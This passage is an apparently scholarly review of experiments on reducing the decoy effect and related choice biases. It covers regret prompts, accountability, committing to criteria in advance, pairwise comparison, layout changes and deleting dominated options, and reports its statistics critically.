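The second experiment also listed the options in a fixed order, with the competitor first, the target second and the decoy third. A preference for the first position would lower the target's share, and a preference for the middle would raise it. All three groups saw the same order, so it cannot by itself explain why they differed. However, 50% may not be the right benchmark for "no decoy effect", and the regret prompt may have led people to return to the option at the top of the table.

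There is also some sign that the regret group overcorrected. The more popular option got 56% of the group's choices when the decoy favoured it and 73% when the decoy favoured its rival, which is the reverse of a decoy effect. The difference of −17 points has a confidence interval from about −37 to +4, so it may be due to chance, but a study meant to show that the bias had gone would need to rule out repulsion as well as attraction.

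The prompt does not seem to have made people choose carelessly. None of the 119 students who read it in the two experiments picked a decoy. In the second experiment, 65% of them chose the more popular option, close to the 68% of controls who did, so they were not choosing at random between the remaining two. It is harder to say whether their choices were better, because neither task had a right answer.

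### A reason that satisfies other people

Connolly and colleagues explain both results by proposing that the dominance argument satisfies an audience but not a self-critical chooser. The argument is weak because it leaves out the competitor, but it is true whatever the listener values, so it is useful for defending a choice to strangers.

The part about other people has independent support. Simonson asked 100 psychology students to predict how a marketing class would judge particular choices. After allowing for each option's own merits, the students expected an option that dominated a decoy to attract less criticism and thought it would be easier to justify. In another study, 21 graduate students thought aloud while choosing. One had rated the importance of distance in choosing a supermarket as 10 out of 10, and variety as 4. This student first picked the nearest shop, but switched to another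 after noticing that it was half a mile closer than the third and had more items.

The evidence on the contrast between justifying a choice to other people and to oneself comes from ratings that students gave after choosing in Connolly and colleagues' second experiment. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they had thought about each. Concern about justifying the choice to others averaged 3.68 in the accountability group and just under 3 in the other two groups. Concern about justifying it to themselves averaged 4.42 in the regret group and about 3.5 in the others. Each extra point of concern about others went with 44% higher odds of choosing the target, and each extra point of concern about oneself went with 38% lower odds.

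These concerns account for only part of the difference between the groups. With both of them in the model, accountable students' odds of choosing the target were still 2.8 times those of regret-prompted students. How much a student had thought about regret and self-blame did not significantly predict the choice (p = .23). Connolly and colleagues take this as a sign that justification, rather than regret, affected the choices. It could also mean that the regret prompt changed choices in a way the questions did not capture. For example, the prompt told students that they might wish they had picked "one of the other jobs", which could have drawn their attention back to the competitor.

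Two raters coded whether each student's essay pointed out that the target dominated the decoy. Of the 53 students who had pointed this out, 52 chose the target, compared with 98 of the 189 who had not. Accountable students pointed it out more often than controls (38% against 15%), as the explanation predicts. But they also wrote longer essays, typically about 42 words against 12, so they may have mentioned dominance more often just because they wrote more.

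Students given the regret prompt mentioned dominance about as often as controls did (14% against 15%). If the prompt had worked by getting students to abandon the dominance argument, they should have mentioned it less. The rate may already have been too low to fall much, and students who considered the argument and dropped it had no need to write it down. Still, the explanation's central step is that students rejected the argument, and the essays don't show anyone doing so.

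All of this evidence came after the choice, when people may have been making sense of what they had already done. People are more likely to write that the target beats the decoy if they have just chosen the target than if they have chosen the competitor. Connolly and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and say they feared that asking earlier would change how people decided. An experiment could avoid it by varying what the audience will accept, for instance by telling some accountable students that the evaluator gives no credit for beating a third option, but none of the three teams did this.

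The results count against the rival explanation that the decoy effect comes entirely from stretching the range of scores. All three groups saw the same numbers, so under that explanation a paragraph about regret should have made no difference. Range effects could still contribute when people are not thinking hard enough to correct for them.

### Regret salience in other experiments

The only independent replication discussed here is Xiao's. It failed to confirm the regret result but did not refute it, because the decoy effect was much smaller in that study. This left less bias to remove, and detecting a reduction would take a larger sample. Both positive results come from one team, which studied business students at one kind of university choosing among hypothetical options.

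Connolly and Reb tried regret prompts on two other effects. The first is the select/reject effect, in which people favour an option with striking strengths and weaknesses when asked which one to take, but turn against it when asked which one to reject. Seventy students chose between a job that was average throughout and one with excellent training, location and benefits but high stress, short holidays and poor promotion prospects. Without a regret prompt, they liked the uneven job less when asked to reject a job than when asked to take one. With the prompt, the wording of the task had no significant effect. Judging by the test statistics, the remaining difference ran in the opposite direction, which is another hint of overcorrection. The prompt also told students that the decision would be hard to reverse, which may explain part of its effect.

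In the other experiment, students filled in a missing score so that a $299 bicycle and a $599 bicycle were equally attractive to them, said whether price or ride quality mattered more, and then chose a bicycle. Without a prompt, 72% took the bicycle that was better on the attribute they had called more important, compared with 94% with a regret prompt. Here the prompt made people rely more on a simple reason. Connolly and Reb consider this harmless because the reason only broke a tie between equally attractive bicycles.

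Regret salience therefore seems to strengthen reasons that people find acceptable and weaken those they don't, so its value as a debiasing method depends on whether people can recognise a bad reason. In a pretest, 32 students read about someone who had chosen under the influence of a decoy and rated the behaviour on scales from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning less reasonable. The average was 3.07, close to the midpoint, compared with 1.86 for relying on the most important attribute. The students thought the decoy reasoning was worse, but they hardly condemned it, and people who find it sensible might rely on it more when they think about regret.

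### When accountability helps with other biases

The decoy results fit broader evidence that the effect of accountability depends on how it is arranged. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on a wide range of judgments and choices and found that accountability could weaken a bias, leave it unchanged or amplify it. It is most likely to help when people do not know the audience's views, when the audience is interested in how they reach a judgment, and when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be held accountable.

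Each condition removes a way to avoid careful thought. People who know what the audience thinks can adopt its view. People who must defend a result have an incentive to make it look good, whereas having to defend a process gives them an incentive to think it through. People who have already committed themselves will look for arguments for what they said. When people can't do any of these things, they often turn to what Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism, in which they try to anticipate a critic's objections.

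In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience, and said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment and choice. In a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis, Tetlock and Mellers argued that any accountability scheme would need careful calibration and controlled field trials before wider use.

The decoy experiments met most of these conditions. Simonson's students did not know what their classmates preferred, and they heard about the evaluation before choosing. Connolly and colleagues also told students in advance that they would be evaluated, by someone whose views they did not know, and asked them to account for their decision process. Poorly designed accountability therefore seems unlikely to explain the disappointing results. One condition is doubtful, since students may not have had much respect for the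 judgment of classmates or an unnamed graduate student.

A more likely reason is that the conditions help people anticipate objections, and an audience of strangers raises no obvious objection to the dominance argument. An unknown audience may even increase the bias. A chooser who knows that the evaluator cares most about promotion can defend or reject Job 2 on that basis. Without such knowledge, the chooser has only the dominance argument, which doesn't depend on shared priorities. Simonson likewise expected that when people choose for a spouse or a colleague whose tastes they know, this knowledge would often override the decoy's influence.

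Lerner and Tetlock also concluded, in a passage that Connolly and colleagues quote, that accountability does not reduce biases that come purely from not knowing a formal rule of choice. One such rule may be that a dominated option should not affect the choice between the others. Being motivated to think harder does little to help someone who doesn't know that the dominance argument is a mistake.

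In all these experiments, accountability meant that participants expected to explain their choices. They gave the explanation afterwards, if at all, so the results do not show what happens when people must write out their reasons before they decide. Writing the reasons first is closer to what a language model does when users ask it to justify its choice.

### Process against outcome accountability

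The preference for process accountability comes in large part from a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more money into a failing project because of what has already been spent. Holding people accountable for their decision process reduced escalation, while holding them accountable for the outcome tended to increase it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later repeated the experiment using closely matched materials and procedure. They did not find the original effects, so they ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability. An online atlas of replications hosted by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists theirs as the only replication of Simonson and Staw's paper and marks it as failed.

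Vieider reported in 2009 that accountability reduced loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) tested whether process or outcome accountability was responsible, and found no effect of either in two experiments.

Results on accuracy are more encouraging but depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability when each cue contributed separately to the answer. It lost this advantage in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depended on the others. The paper's explanation is that process accountability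 improves step-by-step analysis, which works only if the problem can be taken apart. A table of jobs with two scores each is very easy to take apart, yet process accountability did not protect people from the decoy. Better analysis of each score does not tell a chooser how to trade one off against the other.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis, combines nine experiments from seven studies.

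| Tasks | Experiments | Difference in performance, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 0.09 in favour of outcome accountability | 0.21 in favour of outcome to 0.03 in favour of process |
| Simple | 3 | 0.96 in favour of process accountability | 0.72 to 1.20 |
| Complex | 6 | 0.48 in favour of outcome accountability | 0.33 to 0.62 |

A difference of 0.96 standard deviations is large enough to put the average person under process accountability ahead of about 83% of those under outcome accountability. But the figure comes from only three experiments, in which people generated product ideas, judged job interviews and predicted how applicants would do on an orderly task. The results also varied so much within each group of tasks that the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The list of experiments in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus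 on Performance* also contains apparent errors, including identical group sizes for two unrelated experiments and a row that lists no participants in the process group.

Even without these problems, the averages would provide little evidence about choice biases. The nine experiments measured performance in forecasting, negotiation, idea generation and similar tasks, and none measured a decoy effect. They also compared process accountability with outcome accountability, so a positive result could mean that process accountability helped or that outcome accountability did harm. The evidence comparing the two forms on decoy effects comes from the hiring experiment by Slaughter and colleagues, in which process accountability did worse.

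## Laboratory experiments on setting criteria before seeing the options

People who expect to justify a choice can still pick their reasons after seeing the options. Committing to criteria in advance is meant to prevent this. It reduced bias in experiments on hiring and on judging scientific evidence, but a later study with more statistical power did not find the hiring bias. No published experiment appears to have tested whether it reduces the decoy effect.

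### Redefining merit to fit the candidate

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, proposed that people can discriminate without misjudging anyone's abilities, by deciding what a job requires after seeing who has applied and settling on whatever the person they favour has. In the first of three experiments, male and female applicants for police chief had either street experience or formal education. Evaluators saw the same strengths and weaknesses in both sexes, but shifted their views about what a police chief needs towards the male applicant's strengths. In the second, the job was a professorship in women's studies, and the shift favoured women.

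Suppose an evaluator scores an applicant 8 for street experience and 4 for education. The overall score is 6.8 if street experience counts for 70%, and 5.2 if it counts for 30%. Someone who uses the first weight for a man and the second for a woman treats identical applications differently, even though every individual score is fair. The evaluator may not notice, because both weights are defensible. In Uhlmann and Cohen's data, people who shifted the criteria to suit male candidates also considered themselves more objective.

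Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) had described the same habit a year earlier in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*. Across six studies of hiring and college admissions, people whose decisions depended on gender or race justified them by inflating the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications, whether they were favouring their own group or another one. Norton and colleagues argue that such reasoning makes people look unbiased to others as well as to themselves. If so, an audience will often accept it, which is another reason to doubt that accountability would prevent it.

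Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment, with 117 people, tested the remedy by having some participants commit to hiring criteria before learning whether the candidate for police chief was a man or a woman. The table gives the average ratings by male participants, who read applications that differed only in the candidate's gender.

| Candidate | Without prior commitment | With prior commitment |
|---|---|---|
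| Man | 6.06 | 5.07 |
| Woman | 4.53 | 5.31 |
| Man's advantage | 1.53 | −0.24 |

Committing to criteria in advance lowered the man's rating by about a point and raised the woman's by about 0.8. The average of the two ratings hardly changed (5.30 without commitment and 5.19 with it), so men who committed in advance were not harsher or more generous overall.

This is the result people usually have in mind when they recommend setting criteria first, and it is fragile. The design divides participants into eight groups by their own gender, the candidate's gender and whether they committed in advance, with about 15 people per group if the groups were equal in size. The claim that commitment affected men's and women's judgments differently rests on a three-way interaction with a p value of .04. An estimate with that p value has a 95% confidence interval running from just above zero to nearly twice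 the estimate. Even if the true effect were as large as the observed one, an identical experiment would reach significance only slightly more than half the time.

The small groups also make it hard to tell whether the bias had disappeared. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval around the remaining difference of −0.24 would run from about 1.4 points in the woman's favour to about 0.9 in the man's. As with regret salience, the comparison between the two columns is better evidence than the near-zero figure in the second column.

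Commitment might also have worked by alerting participants to possible bias, but evidence on another hiring bias makes this less likely. In *Reducing Physical Attractiveness Bias*, Rohner, Waldén and colleagues warned participants that looks can influence hiring decisions, but they still favoured attractive applicants. People who are warned to be fair can still decide how much each criterion counts after seeing the applicants.

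### A replication without the bias

Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, used the police chief task again in *Creative destruction in science* (2020), with a much more powerful design. They combined materials from the first experiment in the 2005 paper with those from a 2007 study by Uhlmann and Cohen, in which making people feel objective had increased discrimination against women.

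The replication did not find the original bias. Male evaluators rated female candidates slightly higher than male ones, by 0.13 standard deviations, which puts the average woman ahead of about 55% of the men. Female evaluators rated male candidates 0.02 standard deviations higher than female ones. The candidate's gender also had no overall effect on the criteria, so the replication found no sign of the proposed mechanism working against women.

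Other researchers had expected a different result. Tierney and colleagues asked 194 scientists to forecast the results, and 184 predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women. On average they expected a difference of 0.36 standard deviations.

Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the commitment experiment, so their results don't show that commitment fails, but they do weaken the case for it. The benefit found in 2005 was the difference between a group with a large bias and a group without one. If chance inflated the first group's bias, it inflated the apparent benefit by the same amount.

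The original bias may also have been real but faded in the more than ten years between the studies, as attitudes to women at work changed. Tierney and colleagues found most support for another explanation, that people who know about psychology experiments favour women to avoid looking sexist. Participants who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the female candidate, and so were those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs.

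In the replication, participants who considered themselves highly objective set hiring criteria that favoured women, which suggests that people may still bend criteria, though in the other direction. Committing to criteria before learning the candidate's gender should prevent this too, because it should work whichever gender the evaluator prefers, but the replication had no commitment condition to test that.

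### Judging a method before seeing its results

The second line of evidence comes from studies of how people judge research. People can reject a study's method when the result contradicts their beliefs and accept the same method when the result is welcome, much as an employer might change a job's requirements to suit an applicant.

Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, tested commitment on people who were or expected to become parents. They read about purported studies comparing the effects of home care and day care on children. The studies used either random assignment, in which chance decides which care each child receives, or statistical matching, in which researchers compare children who are similar in other respects. Some participants said which method they considered more valid before learning the results.

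Participants who had not committed to criteria in advance rated the evidence according to their beliefs, rejecting the method and findings of a study that contradicted their view of child care. Among those who had committed, initial beliefs did not predict the ratings, and participants changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence.

The materials came from a 2011 experiment by Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross, which focused on people whose beliefs conflicted with their desires. They thought home care was better for children but intended to use day care, and they favoured whichever method made day care look harmless. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed Ebersole's much larger dataset and found the opposite, that people in this position judged the methods by their beliefs rather than their hopes.

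Commitment therefore reduced the influence of beliefs, but the experiment could not show whether it also reduces wishful thinking, because participants showed none. This matters for hiring, where Uhlmann and Cohen argue that people change the criteria to reach a conclusion they want.

Ebersole's earlier experiments suggest that recording a prediction keeps people from later understating the gap between what they expected and what happened. Some participants predicted how well they would do on a hard set of anagrams, and others reported afterwards what they would have predicted. Predictions made beforehand were further from the actual scores, so the people who made them had more of a surprise to explain, and they changed their view of their own verbal ability more. Follow-up experiments indicated that this difference was not because people misremembered how they had originally rated their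 ability.

*Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) reports four preregistered experiments that used a related method, with 4,010 participants in total. Participants read a summary of a politically sensitive study, such as one finding that capital punishment reduces murder rates or one finding that trigger warnings do not reduce anxiety. They rated the quality of the study's method either before or after seeing its results.

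In all four experiments, people who rated a study's method already knowing the results were more influenced by their prior beliefs than people with similar attitudes who rated it before seeing the results. Most of the bias came from marking down studies with unwelcome results, and less came from praising studies with welcome ones. Rating the method blind also affected how credible people later found unwelcome results and how they revised their beliefs.

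The blind group is a baseline, like the two-option list in a decoy experiment. People on opposite political sides might value different kinds of evidence for reasons unrelated to the result. Celniker measured attitudes before assigning people to groups, so any such lasting difference should appear in both. Only the extra influence of beliefs in the informed group counts as bias.

### Is it wrong to judge a method by its result?

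Some psychologists defend people who rate a study lower because its result surprises them. Suppose a sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time. A reader thinks there is an 80% chance that home care is better and a 50% chance that a particular study is sound. A sound study would contradict the reader with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a flawed one with probability 0.5. If the study does contradict the reader, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it is sound falls to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or 34%. If it agrees with the reader, that probability rises to 60%.

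So a careful reader can reasonably trust the second study more than the first. Celniker replies that this reasoning does not extend to specific features of a method. The size of a sample does not depend on what the study found, and neither does how well a murder rate measures violent crime. The experiments therefore included questions about features like these, separate from questions about how credible the findings were.

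The reply holds for features that readers can see on the page, but the calculation still applies to hidden ones, such as coding errors. For those, forbidding people to revise a rating after seeing the results would discard information. Whether greater belief change after commitment makes people more accurate therefore depends on how good the new evidence is compared with what they knew before.

Accuracy is easier to check when a task has a right answer, as in Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023). They studied an error people make when they interpret information about an individual by contrasting that person with a reference group. The error disappeared when people received the information before learning the person's group, and also when they could not contrast different groups. Removing the error made it possible to reduce discrimination substantially without lowering accuracy. Of these results,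 this is the closest to the decoy effect, because the error comes from a comparison that should not matter. But the remedy was to change the order of information, without requiring anyone to state criteria.

### The missing test on decoys

No experiment appears to have tested whether pre-commitment reduces the decoy effect. In such an experiment, some people would fix their weights or cut-offs before seeing a list with a decoy, and researchers would compare their choices with those of people who had fixed nothing. The advice to set criteria in advance as a protection against decoys therefore rests on theory and on evidence about other biases.

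The gap matters because the biases differ. A hiring manager who bends the criteria has a favourite and needs a reason for choosing that person. Setting criteria before learning a candidate's gender works because the manager doesn't yet know which person the criteria will help. In the job example, the student has no favourite between Jobs 1 and 2 until the decoy is added. A job seeker who sets criteria before seeing any jobs also doesn't know which job the criteria will help, but later sees the whole list and can still be drawn to the job that is obviously better than the decoy.

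The closest evidence is the experiment by Carlson and Bond mentioned earlier, in which showing people the attribute levels before the menu weakened the decoy effect. Those participants could work out what they valued, but they didn't have to commit to any criteria. In Simonson's think-aloud study, the student who switched supermarkets had rated distance far above variety. This single case can't show how common such switches are, but it is a reason for caution because it illustrates that someone can have a clear view of what matters and not use it to choose.

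In Castillo's experiments, the decoy effect was no stronger when decoys made the attribute ranges twice as wide as typical decoys do. It should have been stronger if a wider range makes people give an attribute less weight. If decoys do not work by changing the weights, stating the weights beforehand does not address the cause of the effect, and any benefit would have to come from using the weights to calculate the answer. Other studies, described earlier, found that distant decoys have stronger effects, so it is still unclear whether decoys change the weights.

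Theoretical models also differ on whether fixing a list of criteria, without weights, would be enough to prevent the decoy effect. It would not be enough in the rank-based model by Basu Mallik and colleagues described earlier. It would be in a model they compare it with, where a decoy can reverse a preference only by changing which attributes the chooser considers relevant.

Intuitions about bias are often wrong, so they are a poor substitute for testing. Almost all the scientists who made forecasts for Tierney and colleagues were wrong about the direction of men's bias. *Misplaced intuitions in interventions to reduce attractiveness based discrimination* (2022) reports that people who tried to predict which interventions would reduce discrimination based on attractiveness did worse than chance more often than they did better.

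A proper test would need several groups, because "setting criteria" can mean different things. One group might rate the importance of interesting work and promotion prospects, another might fix exact weights and scales, and a third might also use them to calculate each job's total before choosing. A control group would spend the same time on an unrelated rating task. If the decoy effect shrank only in the group that calculated totals, the benefit would come from the arithmetic rather than from committing to criteria.

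Such a test would need to be much larger than the early decoy experiments. If the target's share is 58% in the control group and commitment reduces it to 50%, a study needs about 600 choices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If commitment only halves the effect, to 54%, the study needs about 2,400 in each group.

### Some fixed rules are open to decoys

Even people who follow their announced criteria exactly can be vulnerable to decoys, depending on their rule. The table applies five rules to the jobs from the first example. Job 1 scores 83 for interest and 34 for promotion, and Job 2 scores 74 and 43. Of the two decoys, Job 3(a) scores 71 and 43, and Job 3(b) scores 80 and 34. Ties go to the more interesting job.

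| Rule announced in advance | Jobs 1 and 2 only | With Job 3(a) | With Job 3(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, with interest at 55% and promotion at 45% of raw points | Job 1 | Job 1 | Job 1 |
| Interest of at least 75, then best promotion | Job 1 | Job 1 | Job 1 |
| Interest within 10 points of the best, then best promotion | Job 2 | Job 2 | Job 2 |
| Drop the job with the lowest interest, then best promotion | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 1 |
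| "Interest and promotion both matter" | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

Adding the decoy, Job 3(a), reverses the result of the fourth rule, even though the rule sounds as firm as the others. Without the decoy, Job 2 drops out because it has the least interesting work. Once Job 3(a) is added, it drops out instead, and Job 2 wins on promotion. An employer who always cuts the weakest candidate on one criterion before comparing the rest on another would have the same problem.

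The third rule also depends on which options are listed, but a decoy cannot affect it. The target is at least as good as the decoy on every attribute, so adding the decoy never changes the best scores. A decoy can change the lowest score, the average or the number of options that an option outranks. Someone who wants to avoid being swayed by decoys should therefore compare options with a fixed standard or the best available score on each attribute, and avoid rules that use the worst score, the average or the ranking.

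The fixed cut-off in the second rule removes the decoy's influence, but it has a different weakness. A one-point difference that the job seeker may not care about decides the result. Job 2 scores 74, just short of the cut-off of 75, so the rule picks Job 1. If the job seeker had set the cut-off at 73, Job 2 would have passed and won on promotion.

### How commitment can fail

Setting criteria early makes them consistent, but it does not ensure that they are fair or well chosen. Uhlmann and Cohen compared ratings of applicants who differed only in gender, so any rule that ignored gender would have produced equal ratings, even if it was bad at identifying good police chiefs. Before seeing any applications, an evaluator who wants to hire a man can also choose criteria that men are more likely to meet, and committing to those criteria then preserves the bias and makes it look principled.

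Criteria set in advance can also lead to a bad choice when nobody intends to discriminate. A job seeker who overestimates how much promotion will matter, and gives it 90% of the weight, will resist every decoy and still take the wrong job. Earlier decoys may also shape the weights. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* describes an experiment in which people made six choices among personal computers, some from lists with decoys and some from pairs. Those who had chosen targets from the lists with decoys were later less susceptible to the compromise effect than people who had chosen the same number of equivalent computers from pairs. The proposed explanation is that people learn how much weight to give each attribute by choosing a dominating option, and keep using those weights later. If so, criteria that someone writes down after years of shopping from lists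 with decoys may already be influenced by those decoys.

Evaluators who can no longer adjust the weights can still bias the scores if the criteria are vague. Uhlmann and Cohen's evaluators rated men's and women's traits alike, but the applications described those traits clearly. When an application is ambiguous, an evaluator can read the same story as a sign of leadership in one person and of arrogance in another. The more weight a criterion has, the more a biased score changes the total. If street experience counts for 70%, raising a favourite's score for it by one point adds 0.7 points to the total.

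Vague criteria also leave a job seeker open to influence by decoys. Suppose someone resolves to take the job with the best promotion prospects, provided the work is "interesting enough", but sets no minimum score for interest. A job that scores 74 for interest may then seem interesting enough because it is next to one that scores 71. Employers who use structured interviews or hiring rubrics try to prevent this problem by defining what each score means.

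Finally, the criteria may leave out something important. A job seeker who has fixed weights for interest and promotion might then discover that Job 1 requires moving abroad. Ignoring the move would keep the commitment but make the decision worse. Adding it to the criteria is sensible, but the job seeker now knows which job each possible weight would favour, and could choose the weight that favours the job they already prefer, which the commitment was supposed to prevent. A partial solution is to apply the new criterion to every job and ask someone who hasn't seen the list to set its weight.

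## Laboratory experiments on pairwise comparison and removing inferior options

Committing to criteria leaves the decoy on the list, whereas other procedures remove it or change which options people see together. In the experiments so far, comparing options in pairs did not prevent the decoy effect, and the size and direction of the effect depended on which pairs people compared. Making people delete the options they did not want almost eliminated the effect but doubled the time they took.

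### Uncovering two options at a time

Rath and colleagues tested pairwise comparison directly. Their participants saw three blurred boxes on a screen and clicked a button to uncover two. They then had to click on the better one, which blurred both again. They could compare any pair, in any order and as often as they liked, before making a final choice.

In the first experiment, 40 people each made 20 choices between consumer goods that differed on attributes such as price and quality. The target's relative share was 54.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 57%. A decoy effect therefore appeared even though nobody saw all three options at once and everyone had to choose one option from each pair.

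Pairwise viewing may still have weakened the effect, but the experiment can't show this because no group saw the three options together. Hasan and colleagues used two goods from the same set in an ordinary display, and the target's relative share was about 64%. However, they picked those goods because earlier tests with them had produced strong effects, so pairwise viewing may not explain any of the gap between the two studies.

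In the second experiment, each option was a box containing a horizontal and a vertical bar, and 20 people tried to pick the box with the greatest combined length. On every trial, one of the three comparison buttons did not work. Blocking a comparison also changes how long people look at each option, so before the final choice the computer showed each option again on its own to even out the viewing times. If someone had looked at the target for ten seconds and the competitor for six, the computer showed the competitor for four seconds longer than the target.

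| Blocked comparison | Target's relative share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor and decoy | 57.2% | 51% to 63% |
| Target and competitor | 52.0% | 48% to 56% |
| Target and decoy | 42.0% | 38% to 46% |

People favoured the target when they could not compare the competitor with the decoy. They favoured the competitor, a repulsion effect, when they could not compare the target with the decoy. The difference between the conditions was 15.2 percentage points, with an interval from 8.0 to 22.5. This fits the win-counting theory described earlier, because each blocked comparison took away one option's easy win over the decoy.

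Rath and colleagues had planned to test up to 100 people but stopped at 20, when the evidence passed a threshold they had set in advance. Studies that stop early on a strong result tend to overestimate the size of the effect. In an earlier draft, they excluded two people who had failed attention checks and found almost the same difference, 14.9 points. They had predicted the difference between the conditions before collecting data, but whether the effect would reverse was an exploratory question.

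Advice to compare the options in pairs is therefore incomplete. A job seeker who compares Job 2 with Job 3(a), then with Job 1, and stops has made the two comparisons that favoured the target. Skipping the comparison between target and decoy is not safe either, since that favoured the competitor. The reversal may be weaker for jobs than for bars. Rath and colleagues expect blocking to matter less when attributes are hard to trade off, as price and quality are, because the competitor's advantage over the decoy is then less obvious.

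In both experiments, participants always made their final choice from all three options. Neither experiment therefore tested the version of pairwise comparison that should work best in theory, in which people discard the decoy and then compare only the other two options.

Showing options one at a time can also introduce a bias. Hasan and colleagues describe an experiment by Evans and others in which people saw the target first, the decoy second and the competitor last, and were strongly biased towards the competitor. Evans and colleagues explain this by assuming that evidence for an option builds up more slowly once that option is out of sight.

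### Laying out the information by attribute or by option

The layout of a table can influence which comparisons people make without preventing any. Cataldo and Cohen (2018), in *The comparison process as an account of variation*, showed students three apartments, with bars for their size and location ratings. In the attribute layout, the three size bars formed one column and the three location bars another, which made it easy to compare apartments on one attribute. In the option layout, each apartment had its own column, which encouraged people to consider it as a whole.

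Each of the 436 students in the analysis made 144 choices across the two layouts. Some lists contained a decoy. Others contained an extreme option that made the target the middle one, which usually produces a compromise effect. A third kind contained an option similar to the competitor but not dominated by it, which usually takes choices from the competitor and so helps the target (the similarity effect). The table shows how much an option's share of choices changed when the third option favoured it rather than its rival.

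| Third option | Attribute layout | Option layout |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | +10.3 points | +0.9 points |
| Extreme option | +4.7 points | −1.6 points |
| Option similar to the competitor | −3.9 points | +4.0 points |

The decoy effect almost vanished in the option layout, where the 95% interval ran from −0.1 to 1.9 points, so changing a table's layout would be an easy way to reduce that effect. But the third option still influenced choices in both layouts. The option layout also produced a similarity effect and slightly reversed the compromise effect.

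A larger study did not reproduce the result for decoys. Hasan and colleagues showed three options to 999 people in the option layout and 997 in the attribute layout. The target's relative share was 60.2% in the option layout and 60.3% in the attribute layout. It also hardly differed between layouts when the researchers analyzed only bar charts similar to those Cataldo and Cohen had used.

One difference between the studies is that Hasan and colleagues asked each person to make only 12 choices. They suggest that people who face a long series of choices develop shortcuts to save effort, and that these shortcuts may depend more on the layout. If so, the option layout might help someone who screens apartments all day but not someone choosing a home.

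Eye-tracking data also give little support for the idea that layout alters the decoy effect by changing what people compare. Cataldo and Cohen reanalysed an experiment by Noguchi and Stewart, sorting choices by whether people's eyes had moved mostly between options on one attribute or mostly between attributes of one option. The compromise and similarity effects varied with these eye movements as expected, but the decoy effect stayed about the same.

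The order of the options has a more reliable influence. In the experiment by Hasan and colleagues, the target's relative share averaged 62% when the target and decoy were next to each other and 57% when the competitor was between them. It was highest, at 66%, when the order was decoy, target, competitor. Separating the target from the decoy weakens the effect but leaves much of it in place, and anyone who can identify the decoy to separate it could remove it instead.

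### Marking and deleting inferior options

Dimara, Bailly and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, tested two ways of dealing with inferior options. Online participants chose lottery tickets shown as dots on a scatterplot of prize against probability of winning. Each plot contained two undominated tickets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a bigger prize, and some dominated ones. The decoys were close to one of the two undominated tickets. Participants made 20 choices and received a bonus based on how their tickets did in a real draw.

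The measure was how much more often a person chose the ticket likelier to win when the decoys were near it than when they were near its rival. Choosing a dominated ticket was counted as half a choice for each of these two tickets. A score of zero means the decoys had no net influence, and a score of 10 points means the target, the ticket near the decoys, had an average share of 55%.

In the first experiment, Dimara and colleagues outlined the two undominated tickets in orange for one group and told them that these were the best available and that choosing between them was a matter of preference. In the second experiment, one group had to choose by deleting tickets with the mouse until only one was left. An undo button let them correct mistakes.

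| Experiment and group | People | Decoy effect in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: ordinary plot | 100 | 11 | 6 to 16 |
| First: outlined tickets | 107 | 5 | 0.7 to 11 |
| First: reduction | – | 6 | −1 to 12 |
| Second: ordinary plot | 102 | 8 | 4 to 12 |
| Second: deletion | 101 | 1.3 | −1.3 to 4 |
| Second: reduction | – | 7 | 2 to 11 |

Dimara and colleagues describe the evidence for highlighting as weak and the reduction from deletion as strong. The evidence for deletion is clearer because its interval excludes zero, but the two estimated reductions are almost the same size, so the experiments don't show that deletion works better than highlighting. They also show that little of the decoy effect remained after deletion, since a remaining effect above 4 points would be hard to reconcile with the data.

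Highlighting may also have reduced the effect because some people clicked on either outlined ticket without much thought, which would lower the score without improving their decisions. People with outlined tickets finished all 20 choices in 2 minutes 14 seconds on average, compared with 8 minutes 41 seconds for the group without outlines. They also picked dominated tickets more often, in 5.3% of matched pairs of choices compared with 2.4%. Deletion, by contrast, reduced dominated choices from 3.3% to 1.4%.

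### What deletion changes

Deletion is a simple form of elimination by aspects, a strategy the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972. In Tversky's strategy, the chooser sets a minimum for one attribute, rejects every option that falls short, and repeats this with other attributes until one option is left. Participants in the deletion experiment did not have to state a minimum, and nobody told them which tickets were dominated.

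People removed the decoys before choosing between the two good tickets less often than Dimara and colleagues expected. In 65% of trials, at least one decoy was still on the screen when they deleted one of the good tickets. In 30%, they deleted a good ticket within the first fifth of their deletions, which suggests that they had already decided. The decoy effect still nearly disappeared, so removing the decoys before deciding cannot be the whole explanation.

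Time is another possible explanation. The deletion group took 14 minutes 7 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds for the group that clicked on their choice. Participants spent some of the extra time handling the mouse, because Dimara and colleagues had made the deletion area small to prevent accidents. They suggest a test in which the comparison group has to wait as long as deletion takes.

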